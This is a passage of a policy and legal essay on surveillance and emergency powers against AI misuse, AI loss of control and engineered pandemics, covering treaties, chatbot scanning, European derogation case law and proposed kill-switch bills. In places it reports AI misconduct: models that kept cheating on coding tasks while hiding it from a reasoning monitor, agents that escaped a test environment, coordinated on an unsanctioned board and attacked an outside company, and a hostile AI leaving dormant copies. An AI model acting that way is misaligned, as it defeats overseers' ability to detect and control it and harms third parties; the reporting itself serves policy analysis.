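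*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that governments should be able to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. It calls the technical, legal and institutional machinery for doing so an "Off Switch", which would include ways to monitor chips and check that nobody was using them to break a halt. The agenda lists about 400 open questions, including how governments should monitor the chips they know about.

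In November 2025, MIRI researchers proposed a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations and monitor runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about half a million dollars, would have to move it into a monitored facility.

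An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second during training, so 16 of them would take about 18 days to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations and around five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. A small hidden cluster could therefore carry out a run that the treaty meant to monitor, but hardly one that it banned.

Most of the monitoring would apply to chip owners and the customers who rent from them. Almost no private individual owns a cluster of that size. If inspectors found signs of a forbidden run, an inspection would follow, and the run would be stopped if it was confirmed.

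The scheme would miss undeclared chips. It would also weaken as researchers learned to train equally capable models with less computing power, since a fixed limit would then allow more dangerous models. It would do little about existing models, because running a model takes far less hardware than training one.

No government has adopted anything close to this. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report very large training runs and computing clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when a model's training passes 10<sup>25</sup> operations. It does not track chips, and its threshold is ten times the level at which MIRI's draft would ban training.

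### What people ask AI models and what agents do

Most people use AI models that run on the developer's own servers, so the developer receives every question and uploaded file and can scan them all. Leading developers use automated classifiers, programs that sort text by content, to look for requests about biological weapons and other forbidden uses. The developer may just block the answer to a flagged request, or may also send the conversation to a human reviewer, who can close the account or, in rare cases, alert the police.

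OpenAI described this process publicly in August 2025. When a user seems to be planning to hurt others, its systems send the conversation to a small team of reviewers, and the company may contact the police if the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm. Anthropic's published retention terms from the same year allowed it to keep a flagged conversation for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. Such scanning covers hundreds of millions of people, most of whom have no connection with weapons. They include people who confide in a chatbot about their health, marriage or politics.

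In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account for violent content and banned it in June 2025. Staff had considered telling the police but decided against it because they saw no credible or imminent plan. The attacker later opened a second account. After Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned the company's safety staff to Ottawa, OpenAI said it had loosened its criteria for reporting accounts to the police and would have reported the attacker's account under the new ones.

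In this case, the scanning found the right person, but the judgement that followed failed. Lowering the threshold for reporting, which looks like the obvious remedy, would mean acting on vaguer signs, and companies would also report many more novelists, angry teenagers and people in distress. No judge has to approve a report, and the person may never learn of it. The Canadian case is also an imperfect guide to pandemic weapons, because someone planning a shooting may write about violence, whereas someone working on a pathogen might ask a long series of questions that a biology student could also ask.

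Developers' scanning is mostly a matter of company policy, so companies can change it without a parliamentary vote. Users who dislike one company's terms can move to another, and so can attackers.

A separate worry is that AI agents might act against their operators' wishes. These are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, for example by writing and running code. Developers can log each command and have a second AI model review the log. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that a monitor able to read a model's written reasoning caught far more cheating on programming tasks than one that saw only its actions. But when they trained the model to avoid suspicious reasoning, it often kept cheating and stopped writing about it. Such monitoring is promising, but developers can undermine it by training the model against the monitor. It also collects little information about the public when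 the agent is working on the company's own research, because the only messages in the log may be the agent's own.

### Models that run out of sight

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. Its maker does not see what people ask it, users can retrain it to remove refusals, and nobody can recall the copies people already have.

How much this undermines scanning depends on how far open-weight models trail the best commercial ones. The research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), put the gap at six to seven months for cybersecurity. If biology had the same lag, a dangerous ability that first appeared in a scanned commercial model would be available without any scanning about half a year later. The estimate covers only hacking, so the lag for biology could be longer or shorter. Even so, scanning by developers is better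 understood as a way to delay misuse than as a lasting barrier to it.

Barnett and Scher expect the open release of highly capable models to drastically increase the danger from malicious people, for example through biological weapons. Governments could respond by restricting such releases. They could also search private computers for forbidden models, which would be far more intrusive than anything described so far, because a model on a laptop is one file among many. Or they could focus on the steps an attacker must take outside the computer. A DNA supplier can refuse an order regardless of which model helped write it, so the spread of open-weight models strengthens the case for screening orders more than the case for reading everyone's conversations.

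### Pathogens in wastewater and air

Biological monitoring is designed to detect a weapon after its release. Infected people shed genetic material from viruses and bacteria into sewage, often before they see a doctor. Laboratories can test a sewage sample for particular pathogens, or sequence all the genetic material in it to look for unfamiliar ones. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has run a national wastewater system since 2020. The Department of Homeland Security's BioWatch programme has placed air samplers in more than 30 American cities since 2003. Staff have to carry the filters to a laboratory, so a warning can take up to a day and a half.

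A positive result starts a public health response, with more tests to confirm it and then warnings, treatment or vaccines. Finding a virus in a city's sewage does not by itself make anyone a suspect. A sample from a treatment plant mixes the waste of many thousands of people, so testing it is the least personal way to monitor a whole population. Privacy protection weakens when fewer people contribute to the sample, and a test of one building's sewage can point to a few households. Sequencing everything in a sample also picks up human DNA.

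The main limitation of this monitoring is that it detects an attack only after it has happened. Sewage testing cannot detect an outbreak until enough people are infected, and it does not cover places without shared sewers. Air samplers cover only the areas around them. For a pathogen that spreads fast and kills many, detection helps only if health authorities can act on it in time. Gronvall argues for spending more on vaccines and hospital preparedness for both natural and deliberate outbreaks.

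*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, uses COVID-19 as a stress test to diagnose failures in existing biological monitoring. It treats detection as one part of a programme that also includes prevention, tracing an attack to its source, and response. Graham (2026), in *DHS exploring new biosurveillance capabilities as biological threats evolve, officials say*, reports that new technologies are forcing Homeland Security officials to rethink how they detect biological agents.

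### AI research and researchers

Limits on chips would matter less if researchers learned to build dangerous AI systems with very little computing power. MIRI's draft treaty therefore also bans research that advances towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or makes the treaty harder to verify. The ban would cover inventing a better training method, even if the inventor never trained a large model.

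Monitoring researchers would affect far fewer people than scanning chatbots, but it would intrude more on each of them. Ideas about training are harder to track than chips, which have owners and addresses, because an idea can begin in a conversation and spread by email. To enforce the ban, inspectors would need to know what researchers were working on and perhaps whom they were talking to. A flag could lead to an investigation of someone who had only thought about a mathematical problem, so the scheme puts freedom of expression at risk as well as privacy. No state has adopted it, and it would most likely miss researchers who worked alone or in countries outside the agreement.

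The White House's July 2026 policy on high-risk life-science research is a milder precedent. According to Nextgov/FCW's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, wrote that the policy treats some categories of research as too risky to pursue and holds researchers, institutions and funders accountable for evaluating and reporting risks. It supervises projects through the institutions that host and fund them, and gives the state no general view of what biologists say to each other. AI research would be harder to supervise this way because so much of it takes place in private companies that don't need grants.

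The only broader option is to monitor whole populations, and Bostrom's scheme of wearable cameras is the most detailed design for doing so. It would catch some of the cases that narrower schemes miss, such as a lone attacker with an old DNA synthesiser and an open-weight model. No government has proposed it as a defence against engineered pandemics or uncontrolled AI.

### Watching machines and watching people

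The two catastrophes call for different kinds of monitoring. Schemes against the misuse of AI have to look at what people buy, ask or release. An AI system that has escaped control needs chips and electricity to run, so much of the evidence about it lies in data centres and computer logs.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) bases a plan for responding to an AI system's escape from human control on the resources he argues it would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. His measures begin with closer monitoring and the isolation of particular systems, and rise in severe cases to emergency shutdowns of infrastructure. He sets aside how anyone would detect the escape, but his list suggests monitoring these resources rather than citizens.

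Barnett and Scher also separate the two dangers when they rate possible futures. In one, the US government takes over advanced AI development and races to stay ahead. They rate the risk of misuse there as low, since few outsiders would get access, but the risk of loss of control as high. Tight surveillance of the public would not reduce the second risk, because the dangerous system would be the government's own. These ratings are the judgements of two researchers who already favour a halt. But the reasoning doesn't depend on them, because keeping a powerful system away from terrorists is a different task from keeping it under control.

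Monitoring AI hardware can expose private information. A data centre runs its customers' work, so an inspector who examined everything on its chips could see medical records or company secrets. Researchers are developing cryptographic methods to verify how chips are used without revealing the data. In a serious incident, monitoring could extend beyond data centres. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile AI system might leave dormant copies on scattered devices or persuade people to help it. Investigators would then want to search private computers, including those in homes, and question their owners.

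Even so, the distinction should shape what a government may claim to need. A minister who cites loss of control to justify reading the public's messages would have to explain why monitoring AI developers, their agents and their chips would not be enough. Barnett and Scher also see political danger in their own machine-centred approach. They rate the risk of "lock-in", a category that includes a stable global authoritarian regime, as middling under a coordinated halt.

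### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Who collects what, and from whom | A flag leads to | Main gap | Status in December 2026 | Aimed mainly at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA orders | Suppliers check sequences and identities of buyers, mostly scientists | Refusal; report to authorities such as the FBI | Private buyers, short pieces, old machines, foreign suppliers | US policy for federally funded research, in force in stages; wider bills pending | Misuse |
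| Chips and data centres | Inspectors would track chips and large training runs | Inspection; end of the run | Hidden chips; more efficient training; existing models | Proposed; the EU requires notice of very large models | Loss of control, and some misuse |
| Questions to AI models | Developers scan users' conversations | Refusal, human review, ban; sometimes a police report | Open-weight models; innocent-looking questions | Exists, mostly as company policy | Misuse |
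| Actions of AI agents | Developers log commands and reasoning | Review or shutdown of the agent | Agents that hide their intentions; agents run elsewhere | Exists, mostly as company policy | Loss of control |
| Wastewater and air | Health and security agencies take pooled samples from the public | Further tests; public health response | Works only after release; patchy coverage | Exists | Engineered and natural outbreaks |
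| AI research | Inspectors would check researchers' work | Investigation; end of the project | Lone researchers; countries outside the treaty | Proposed | Loss of control |
| Whole populations | The state would record everyone's activities | Questioning or arrest | Sabotage, evasion and error; states themselves | Thought experiment | Misuse |

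## What counts as an emergency

A court first decides whether there was an emergency, and then whether the derogating state went too far. The leading European cases on the first question all concern political violence by an identifiable enemy that had attacked or was said to be about to attack. These cases set a lower threshold than the words "threatening the life of the nation" suggest.

### From Lawless to Belmarsh

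In 1957 Ireland detained Gerard Lawless, who said he had left the Irish Republican Army, for five months without trial. In *Lawless v. Ireland* (1961), the European Court of Human Rights defined a public emergency as an "exceptional situation of crisis or emergency which affects the whole population" and threatens the organised life of the community. The Court accepted that Ireland faced such an emergency, even though its public institutions were still working more or less normally, because a secret army was using violence in Ireland and also operating in Northern Ireland, and had sharply increased its attacks since the autumn of 1956. A fatal ambush near the border, days before the government acted, helped persuade the judges that the danger was imminent.

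The *Greek Case* (1969) went the other way. Army officers seized power in Athens in April 1967, derogated from the Convention and said they had forestalled a communist takeover. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands complained to the European Commission of Human Rights, which examined cases before they could reach the Court. The Commission held that a public emergency must meet four criteria:

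1. It is actual or imminent.
2. Its effects involve the whole nation.
3. It threatens the continuance of the organised life of the community.
4. It is exceptional, meaning that the restrictions the Convention normally permits are plainly inadequate.

The Commission put the burden of proof on the Greek government, which cited strikes, street violence and communist plans for an uprising. The Commission found no proof that a takeover had been imminent, and noted evidence that the police and army had not seriously expected one. A government's conduct before the declaration can therefore count against it. The Strasbourg institutions have hardly ever rejected a claimed emergency since.

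The fullest argument about the threshold came in the litigation over Britain's detentions after September 2001, known as the Belmarsh case after the London prison that held several of the detainees. Nine judges of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, heard it in 2004. Most accepted that there was an emergency, though some had doubts. Lord Bingham thought the question was largely political, so courts should give ministers considerable latitude in answering it. He also reasoned from *Lawless* that if Ireland could find an emergency in 1957, Britain could hardly be criticised for finding one after the attacks on New York and Washington.

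Lord Hoffmann disagreed. He accepted that terrorists could kill many people, but did not think they threatened Britain's institutions or its existence as a civil community. He wrote that Britain might not have survived Hitler but would certainly survive al-Qaeda. In his view, the real threat to the life of the nation came from "laws such as these".

In *A and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court agreed with the majority on this point, although it found the detentions unlawful on other grounds. It held that a state need not wait for disaster before acting, and noted that it had previously accepted emergencies that posed less danger to state institutions than Lord Hoffmann required. In the Court's view, the London bombings of July 2005, which killed 52 people, showed that the danger had been real. Britain had withdrawn its derogation that March, however, and did not make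 a new one in response to the bombings.

*A and Others* is the best precedent for a government that wants to act before an AI catastrophe. It loosens the imminence requirement and gives weight to the judgement of ministers who have seen secret intelligence. But in 2001 al-Qaeda had just killed almost 3,000 people and had said it would attack again. A government worried about a future pandemic weapon might be unable to name either the attacker or the weapon.

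### A danger with no beginning or end

The risk of an AI catastrophe arises from what the technology can do and who can use it, so it may last as long as the technology does, but derogation is meant for temporary events. The *Siracusa Principles* (1984), which a meeting of legal experts drew up to interpret the Covenant, require an actual, clear, present or imminent danger. A state may not impose a measure "merely because of an apprehension of potential danger". The principles do not bind courts, but the standing risk of an AI catastrophe is the kind of potential danger they exclude.

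Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe were 1 per cent every year. The risk would be about 10 per cent over ten years and about 26 per cent over thirty. Few governments would accept that risk if they could avoid it. Yet the chance on any given day would be about 1 in 36,500, and no day would be more dangerous than the one before. A test of imminence depends on a change in the near future, so a steady risk can fail it every day and still eventually cause a disaster.

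If severity could make up for low probability in defining an emergency, the emergency would never end. Bostrom's argument for preventive surveillance depends on this kind of reasoning, in which even a small chance of losing billions of lives is a grave matter. The risk of nuclear war has existed since the middle of the twentieth century, and governments have not generally treated the mere existence of nuclear weapons as grounds for derogation. If expected harm were enough, they could have suspended rights throughout that period, and the concept of an emergency would no longer separate exceptional times from ordinary ones.

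Terrorism is the closest precedent, because it too can go on for decades. In the long emergencies that the European Court has accepted, governments could count attacks, name organisations and point to ceasefires, so a court could ask whether the danger was growing or fading. That is harder for a pandemic weapon that nobody has built, because a year without an attack is consistent with either a rising or a falling risk.

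Specific events arising from the standing risk could meet the test. For example, intelligence might show that a group had made a transmissible pathogen and was preparing to release it, or that an AI system was copying itself between data centres faster than its operators could remove it. A court would probably accept either as an emergency if the possible harm was large enough. Each would also have a recognisable end, when police secured the pathogen or engineers removed the last copy.

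Under the European cases, the general possibility of such an event would not count as an emergency. A government therefore could not use emergency powers to build Bostrom's standby system, and would have to defend it as an ordinary limitation on privacy.

### How present the danger was in 2026

The best experiment on AI and biological skill gives a government little support for declaring an emergency. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to perform tasks in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Together, the tasks modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic material. About 5 per cent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with nearly 7 per cent of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

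The results for individual tasks are less reassuring, because the AI group did better on four of the five. In cell culture, for example, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 per cent of the comparison group, though this difference also fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

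This trial would not support a government's claim that an attack was imminent, or its critics' claim that the danger was absent. Only about nine people in the whole trial completed the core tasks, too few to reveal a modest effect. The models dated from mid-2025 and were much weaker than those available by the end of 2026. An attacker might also have some training, which the participants lacked.

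Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, assesses them against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: a lower one for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with novel weapons. In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

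These findings show that one barrier to an attack has weakened. They do not identify anyone who intends to attack, or show that such a person could do the laboratory work. They would therefore fail the Greek criteria on imminence, and probably on the fourth criterion as well, since the company can respond with safeguards and account bans that need no emergency. They are much stronger grounds for an ordinary limitation, such as mandatory screening of DNA orders, because a legislature may act against a risk that is real but not yet imminent.

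There is also some evidence of intent. *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure of five cases of biological misuse of its models, including one involving a researcher who was studying how H5N1 bird flu adapts to mammals. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to "multiple instances of apparent attempts" to create bioweapons with AI products. The word "apparent" matters because public health researchers also normally study how H5N1 adapts. A court would want to know what each person intended and how far they had got.

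The evidence on loss of control is more concrete because it includes an actual incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Roll Call reported in *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) that OpenAI had been prompting its models to attempt advanced hacking in an internal evaluation of their abilities. The independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

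This event was clearly "actual". It also had the features that make loss of control alarming: the agents cooperated, got past their containment and attacked an outside company that had not agreed to take part. But OpenAI had set them a hacking task, so the break-in is weaker evidence about how agents behave in ordinary work. The event also came nowhere near affecting the whole nation or threatening the organised life of a community, so under the Greek criteria a state could not have derogated because of it.

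A series of such events would make a better case than any single one. California's order describes agents that hacked other companies, sometimes undetected for months. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) reports "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped from test environments. The *Lawless* judges gave weight to a steady rise in attacks, so a government could argue by analogy that a trend in AI incidents shows an approaching danger. It would still have to explain how break-ins at technology companies would grow into a threat to the population.

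To count as an emergency, the same danger must be both imminent and large enough to threaten the nation. A government therefore cannot meet the criteria by combining the actual event at Hugging Face with the scale of harm from a hypothetical pandemic. In December 2026, no public evidence showed a danger from AI that met both criteria.

### Powers to stop a dangerous model

American officials have already used exceptional statutes against AI risks without declaring an AI emergency. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, to let the president direct industry for national defence. The Act also lets the government collect information from companies, even without a declared emergency. President Biden relied on this power in his 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies to report on training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including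 the results of safety tests.

The same order told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. For that part, Biden did rely on an emergency, which President Obama had declared in 2015 over foreign hacking. That emergency became the legal basis for monitoring AI training, and nobody had to show that AI itself met any threshold.

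In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the company, the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to find and exploit security flaws. The order restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. An administration can therefore already cut off the whole public's access to a model, at least briefly, even with a much narrower order.

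Several proposals would give governments an express power to stop a model, but they differ widely on what event or finding would trigger it.

| Measure | Who acts | Trigger | What it allows | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act reporting | President, through the Commerce Department | Training run above a set size | Compulsory reports | Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
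| Export controls on Anthropic models | Commerce Department | Report that researchers had bypassed safeguards | Ban on access by foreign nationals | Imposed and lifted in June 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Certain emergencies, including loss of control | Order to slow or shut down a system | Bill introduced in July 2026 |
| California recommendations | State government | "An emergency" | Immediate shutdown | Published on 18 November 2026 |
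| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary | "A serious and immediate danger" | Emergency halting order | Discussion draft |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A judge in Washington, DC | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Ban on release or use | Anthropic says it will revise the draft |

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, says the homeland security secretary would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence before ordering a shutdown. A company that disobeyed an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. The bill leaves the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure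 Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, to decide which companies, models and incidents it covers, so the department that orders shutdowns would also define much of the power's scope.

Governor Newsom's September order asked California officials to study a kill switch and a wider duty to report loss-of-control incidents. The resulting recommendations would let the state order an immediate shutdown "in an emergency", but the governor's summary does not define what counts as one. The recommendations would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The cap would work as ordinary regulation, since it would aim to reduce the risk of catastrophic harm before any crisis. California would need legislation to create either power.

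California's timetable is also evidence against any claim that the danger was already imminent. Newsom's order gave officials two months to produce recommendations and until December 2027 to complete part of the work on AI auditors. Newsom was not claiming an emergency, but if the state later argued that one had existed all along, a judge who followed the *Greek Case* could cite those dates.

The federal SAFE AI Act began as an outline that Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs describing "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. "Immediate" is close to the imminence that the European cases require, but "serious" is a far lower standard than a threat to the life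 of the nation. The lower standard is defensible because ordering a company to switch off a model intrudes much less on the public than suspending people's rights.

By early December the SAFE outline had become a discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two rivals, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model, which largely removes the need for an emergency trigger at that stage. Under SAFE, the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

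Anthropic's draft has the most exact trigger. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reported thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion, which match the definition of catastrophic risk in California's existing AI safety law. The casualty threshold is close to the death toll of the London bombings. It would fall far short of Lord Hoffmann's idea of an emergency, though the European Court treated an attack of about that size as confirming one.

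Critics of Anthropic's draft AI safety bill objected mainly that its trigger would be too hard to meet. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, wrote that the draft would arguably make it legally harder than it is now to keep a dangerous model off the market. The export controls of June 2026 lend some support to this, since the Commerce Department imposed them without having to prove to a judge that there was an imminent risk of 50 casualties. Evidence that a model could help with a weapon might never show that a particular attack was imminent. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company would change the draft.

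These powers are aimed at models and developers, and none would authorise surveillance of the general public. But officials cannot respond to an incident they have not heard about. California already requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent public threat, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*. These deadlines are of little use if the developer doesn't notice the incident for months. The obvious remedy is closer monitoring of the developer's own agents and computers.

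China's national emergency response plan of February 2025 names AI among the risks that the authorities should monitor, along with dangers such as epidemics and cyberattacks. English translations refer to "mass monitoring", which in Chinese disaster management usually translates *qunce qunfang*, meaning monitoring and prevention by the masses. For example, villagers watch a hillside for cracks and warn officials of a landslide. The Chinese state has extensive powers to monitor the population under other laws, but the phrase is poor evidence that this plan added to them.

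### Triggers fixed in advance

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, warns in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (2026) that growing concern about catastrophic AI risk threatens to make it normal for officials to invoke emergency powers before an emergency occurs. American experience lends his warning some support. The National Emergencies Act does not define an emergency. The law professors Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin write that many emergency powers have become "near-blank checks" for the executive, in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers*, 2026).

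Frazier does not oppose preparation as such. In an earlier paper, *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* (2024), Frazier examined the clauses in state constitutions that keep government running after a disaster, and considered what powers legislatures might need in an AI emergency and for how long. Many of these clauses date from the Cold War and refer to enemy attack. That wording would fit a runaway AI system badly if no hostile state were behind it, and it would be better to settle whether the clauses apply before a crisis than during one.

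Raj Panjabi, formerly the White House's top biosecurity official, argues for deciding early what counts as an emergency. In 2023 he learned that H5N1 had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. If the virus was spreading between people, the government would have had to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days. Panjabi advised against alerting the president because his team had already agreed that its trigger would be sustained human-to-human transmission. Health officials compared data from nearby emergency rooms with data from earlier years and found no unusual rise in cases. The trigger kept the team from overreacting, and it would have made the danger hard to dismiss if case numbers had been high.

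Panjabi proposes three triggers for AI and biology, each with an action attached:

- Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to overcome laboratory problems that used to require expert judgement. The action is independent testing of models before release.
- Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern from a DNA supplier or runs it through an automated laboratory. The action is to build watermarking and tracing into biological design tools.
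- Proof emerges that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires. The action is wider screening by DNA suppliers, automated laboratories and makers of benchtop synthesisers.

These triggers are sensible, and a trial like the one with 153 novices could show whether the first or third had occurred. The actions are less convincing as responses. Independent testing is largely a way to find out whether the first trigger has been met, so it has to exist beforehand, as does tracing. Panjabi complains that nothing followed when AI crossed an earlier threshold because nobody had decided what should, but his own list still leaves some of that undecided. None of his actions requires a declared emergency or surveillance of the whole public.

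Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a stricter form of the same idea. A developer or government commits in advance to having specified protections in place if a model can do a specified dangerous thing, and to stopping development or release until they are. People who disagree about when a danger will arrive can then agree now on what to do if it does. This approach depends on tests detecting the ability in time, which Mowshowitz doubts they will.

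Planners can also prepare without predicting the particular threat. Paul Davis of the RAND Corporation set out the method in *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002). Defence planners who use it build abilities that would help in many crises instead of preparing for one expected enemy. For AI risks, these might include tested shutdown procedures, vaccine factories and enough trained investigators. This approach suits a standing risk well because maintaining stockpiles and running drills requires no emergency to justify it and takes away nobody's rights.

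Frazier's warning and Panjabi's proposal are partly compatible. A legislature can define a trigger in calm conditions without invoking the power, and a precise definition can stop officials from invoking it early. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, for example, ministers may make emergency regulations only if an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur, and the need is urgent. The words "about to occur" allow ministers to act before the harm, but not on a risk that might materialise at any point in the next thirty years.

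The order in which powers take effect also matters. If SAFE became law as drafted, the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders for well over a year before most of the ordinary safety rules applied. During that time, an official worried about a model that was risky but not immediately dangerous would have few other tools, and would be tempted to describe the danger as immediate. The habit Frazier fears could form this way, even under a carefully worded trigger. Bringing the ordinary rules into force sooner would reduce the temptation.

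Officials must also be able to observe the trigger for pervasive monitoring by other means. Sustained transmission of a virus appears in hospital records, a suspicious DNA order appears in a supplier's files, and an escaped AI agent may leave traces in a data centre's logs. A lone attacker with an open-weight model and an old synthesiser might leave no such evidence before the release. If only pervasive monitoring could reveal that attacker, the government could not require evidence of the attacker before monitoring began. It would have to watch everyone all the time, or accept a vaguer trigger that officials could meet whenever they were worried enough.

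## The proportionality test

A danger that falls short of an emergency can still justify restricting rights, provided that the restriction is proportionate. Courts test this by asking four questions about a measure:

1. Legitimate aim: does it serve a purpose that the treaty or constitution accepts as a reason to restrict the right?
2. Suitability: can it actually advance that purpose?
3. Least restrictive means: would a milder measure work about as well?
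4. Balance: is the benefit worth the damage to rights?

A measure must pass every step. A government that cannot explain why a milder measure would fail should therefore lose at the third step, before any judge weighs privacy against the size of the danger. In practice, judges often combine the steps. The European Court of Human Rights also requires a clear basis in law, and in surveillance cases it usually considers that requirement together with necessity.

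### How hard each step is to pass

Almost no surveillance measure fails the first step of the test, which requires a legitimate aim. In its main surveillance cases, the European Court of Human Rights accepted the aims stated by Germany, Hungary, Britain and Russia.

Suitability is also fairly easy to meet, because a measure can be suitable without addressing the whole danger, but it must make sense as a response to that danger. Britain's detention of foreign terrorism suspects failed partly on this ground, because it left equally dangerous British suspects free.

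The third step is more demanding. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Switzerland banned demonstrations, and a Geneva trade union had to cancel its May Day events. In 2022 the European Court found a violation by four votes to three. The majority did not see why a total ban was the least restrictive option when people could still work together indoors in factories and offices. The Court's Grand Chamber later dismissed the case because the union had not first used the Swiss courts, so the reasoning is only an illustration.

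*Human Rights and Judicial Review in Times of Emergency or Crisis* (Jens Elo Rytter, 2025) finds that in a crisis judges defer to governments most on questions of fact, such as how serious a threat is or whether a milder measure would work, and least on questions of value. Their deference on facts makes the third step less strict than it looks. If a milder alternative is obvious, however, judges may ask the government to prove that it would not be enough. In the Belmarsh case, Lord Scott wanted the minister to show why monitoring suspects or restricting their movements, rather than imprisoning them, would not be enough.

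Rytter also expects that once courts have accepted a measure as necessary against a serious threat, they will rarely reject it solely on the balance between the right and the public interest. The right keeps the same weight, but the public interest weighs more as the danger grows. An argument based on human extinction would give the public interest enormous weight.

### "Strictly required" and "necessary in a democratic society"

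Rytter considers the test for derogation, "strictly required", essentially the same as the test for limiting privacy, "necessary in a democratic society", although the first sounds much tougher. In his view, the worse the situation, the more restriction it justifies, whether or not the government has declared an emergency. He suspects that the Swiss ban would have failed the test even under a derogation.

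Derogation matters less for privacy than for rights that leave little room for ordinary limits, such as the right not to be detained without trial.

Courts apply the word "strictly" to how long a measure lasts, where it applies and what it covers. Ní Aoláin adds that a state must justify each measure separately and cannot rely on general references to an unspecified threat. She also argues that judges should defer less the longer an emergency lasts. If courts adopted that view, it would count heavily against monitoring designed to last as long as the technology it guards against.

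EU law has no general emergency clause like Article 15. In *Emergency in the Legal Reasoning of the EU Court of Justice* (2025), Guido Bellenghi explains that the Court applies its ordinary proportionality test and treats the emergency as one factor in it. The Court has repeatedly refused to let governments go beyond the exceptions in EU legislation. In 2025, for example, it held that even a sudden and unforeseeable influx of people seeking protection did not justify departing from the exceptions in the EU's rules on receiving them. The Court would probably also refuse to let a government override EU privacy law by citing an AI emergency.

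### Strasbourg on secret surveillance

The European Court of Human Rights set out its basic approach in *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978). A German law let the authorities open post and tap telephones, and five lawyers complained, though they could not show that anyone had listened to them. The Court still heard the case because the mere existence of such a law threatens everyone who uses the post or a telephone. It upheld the law but warned that such laws could destroy democracy "on the ground of defending it". Given the threat from espionage and terrorism, it accepted some secret surveillance, but only as far as strictly necessary to protect democratic institutions.

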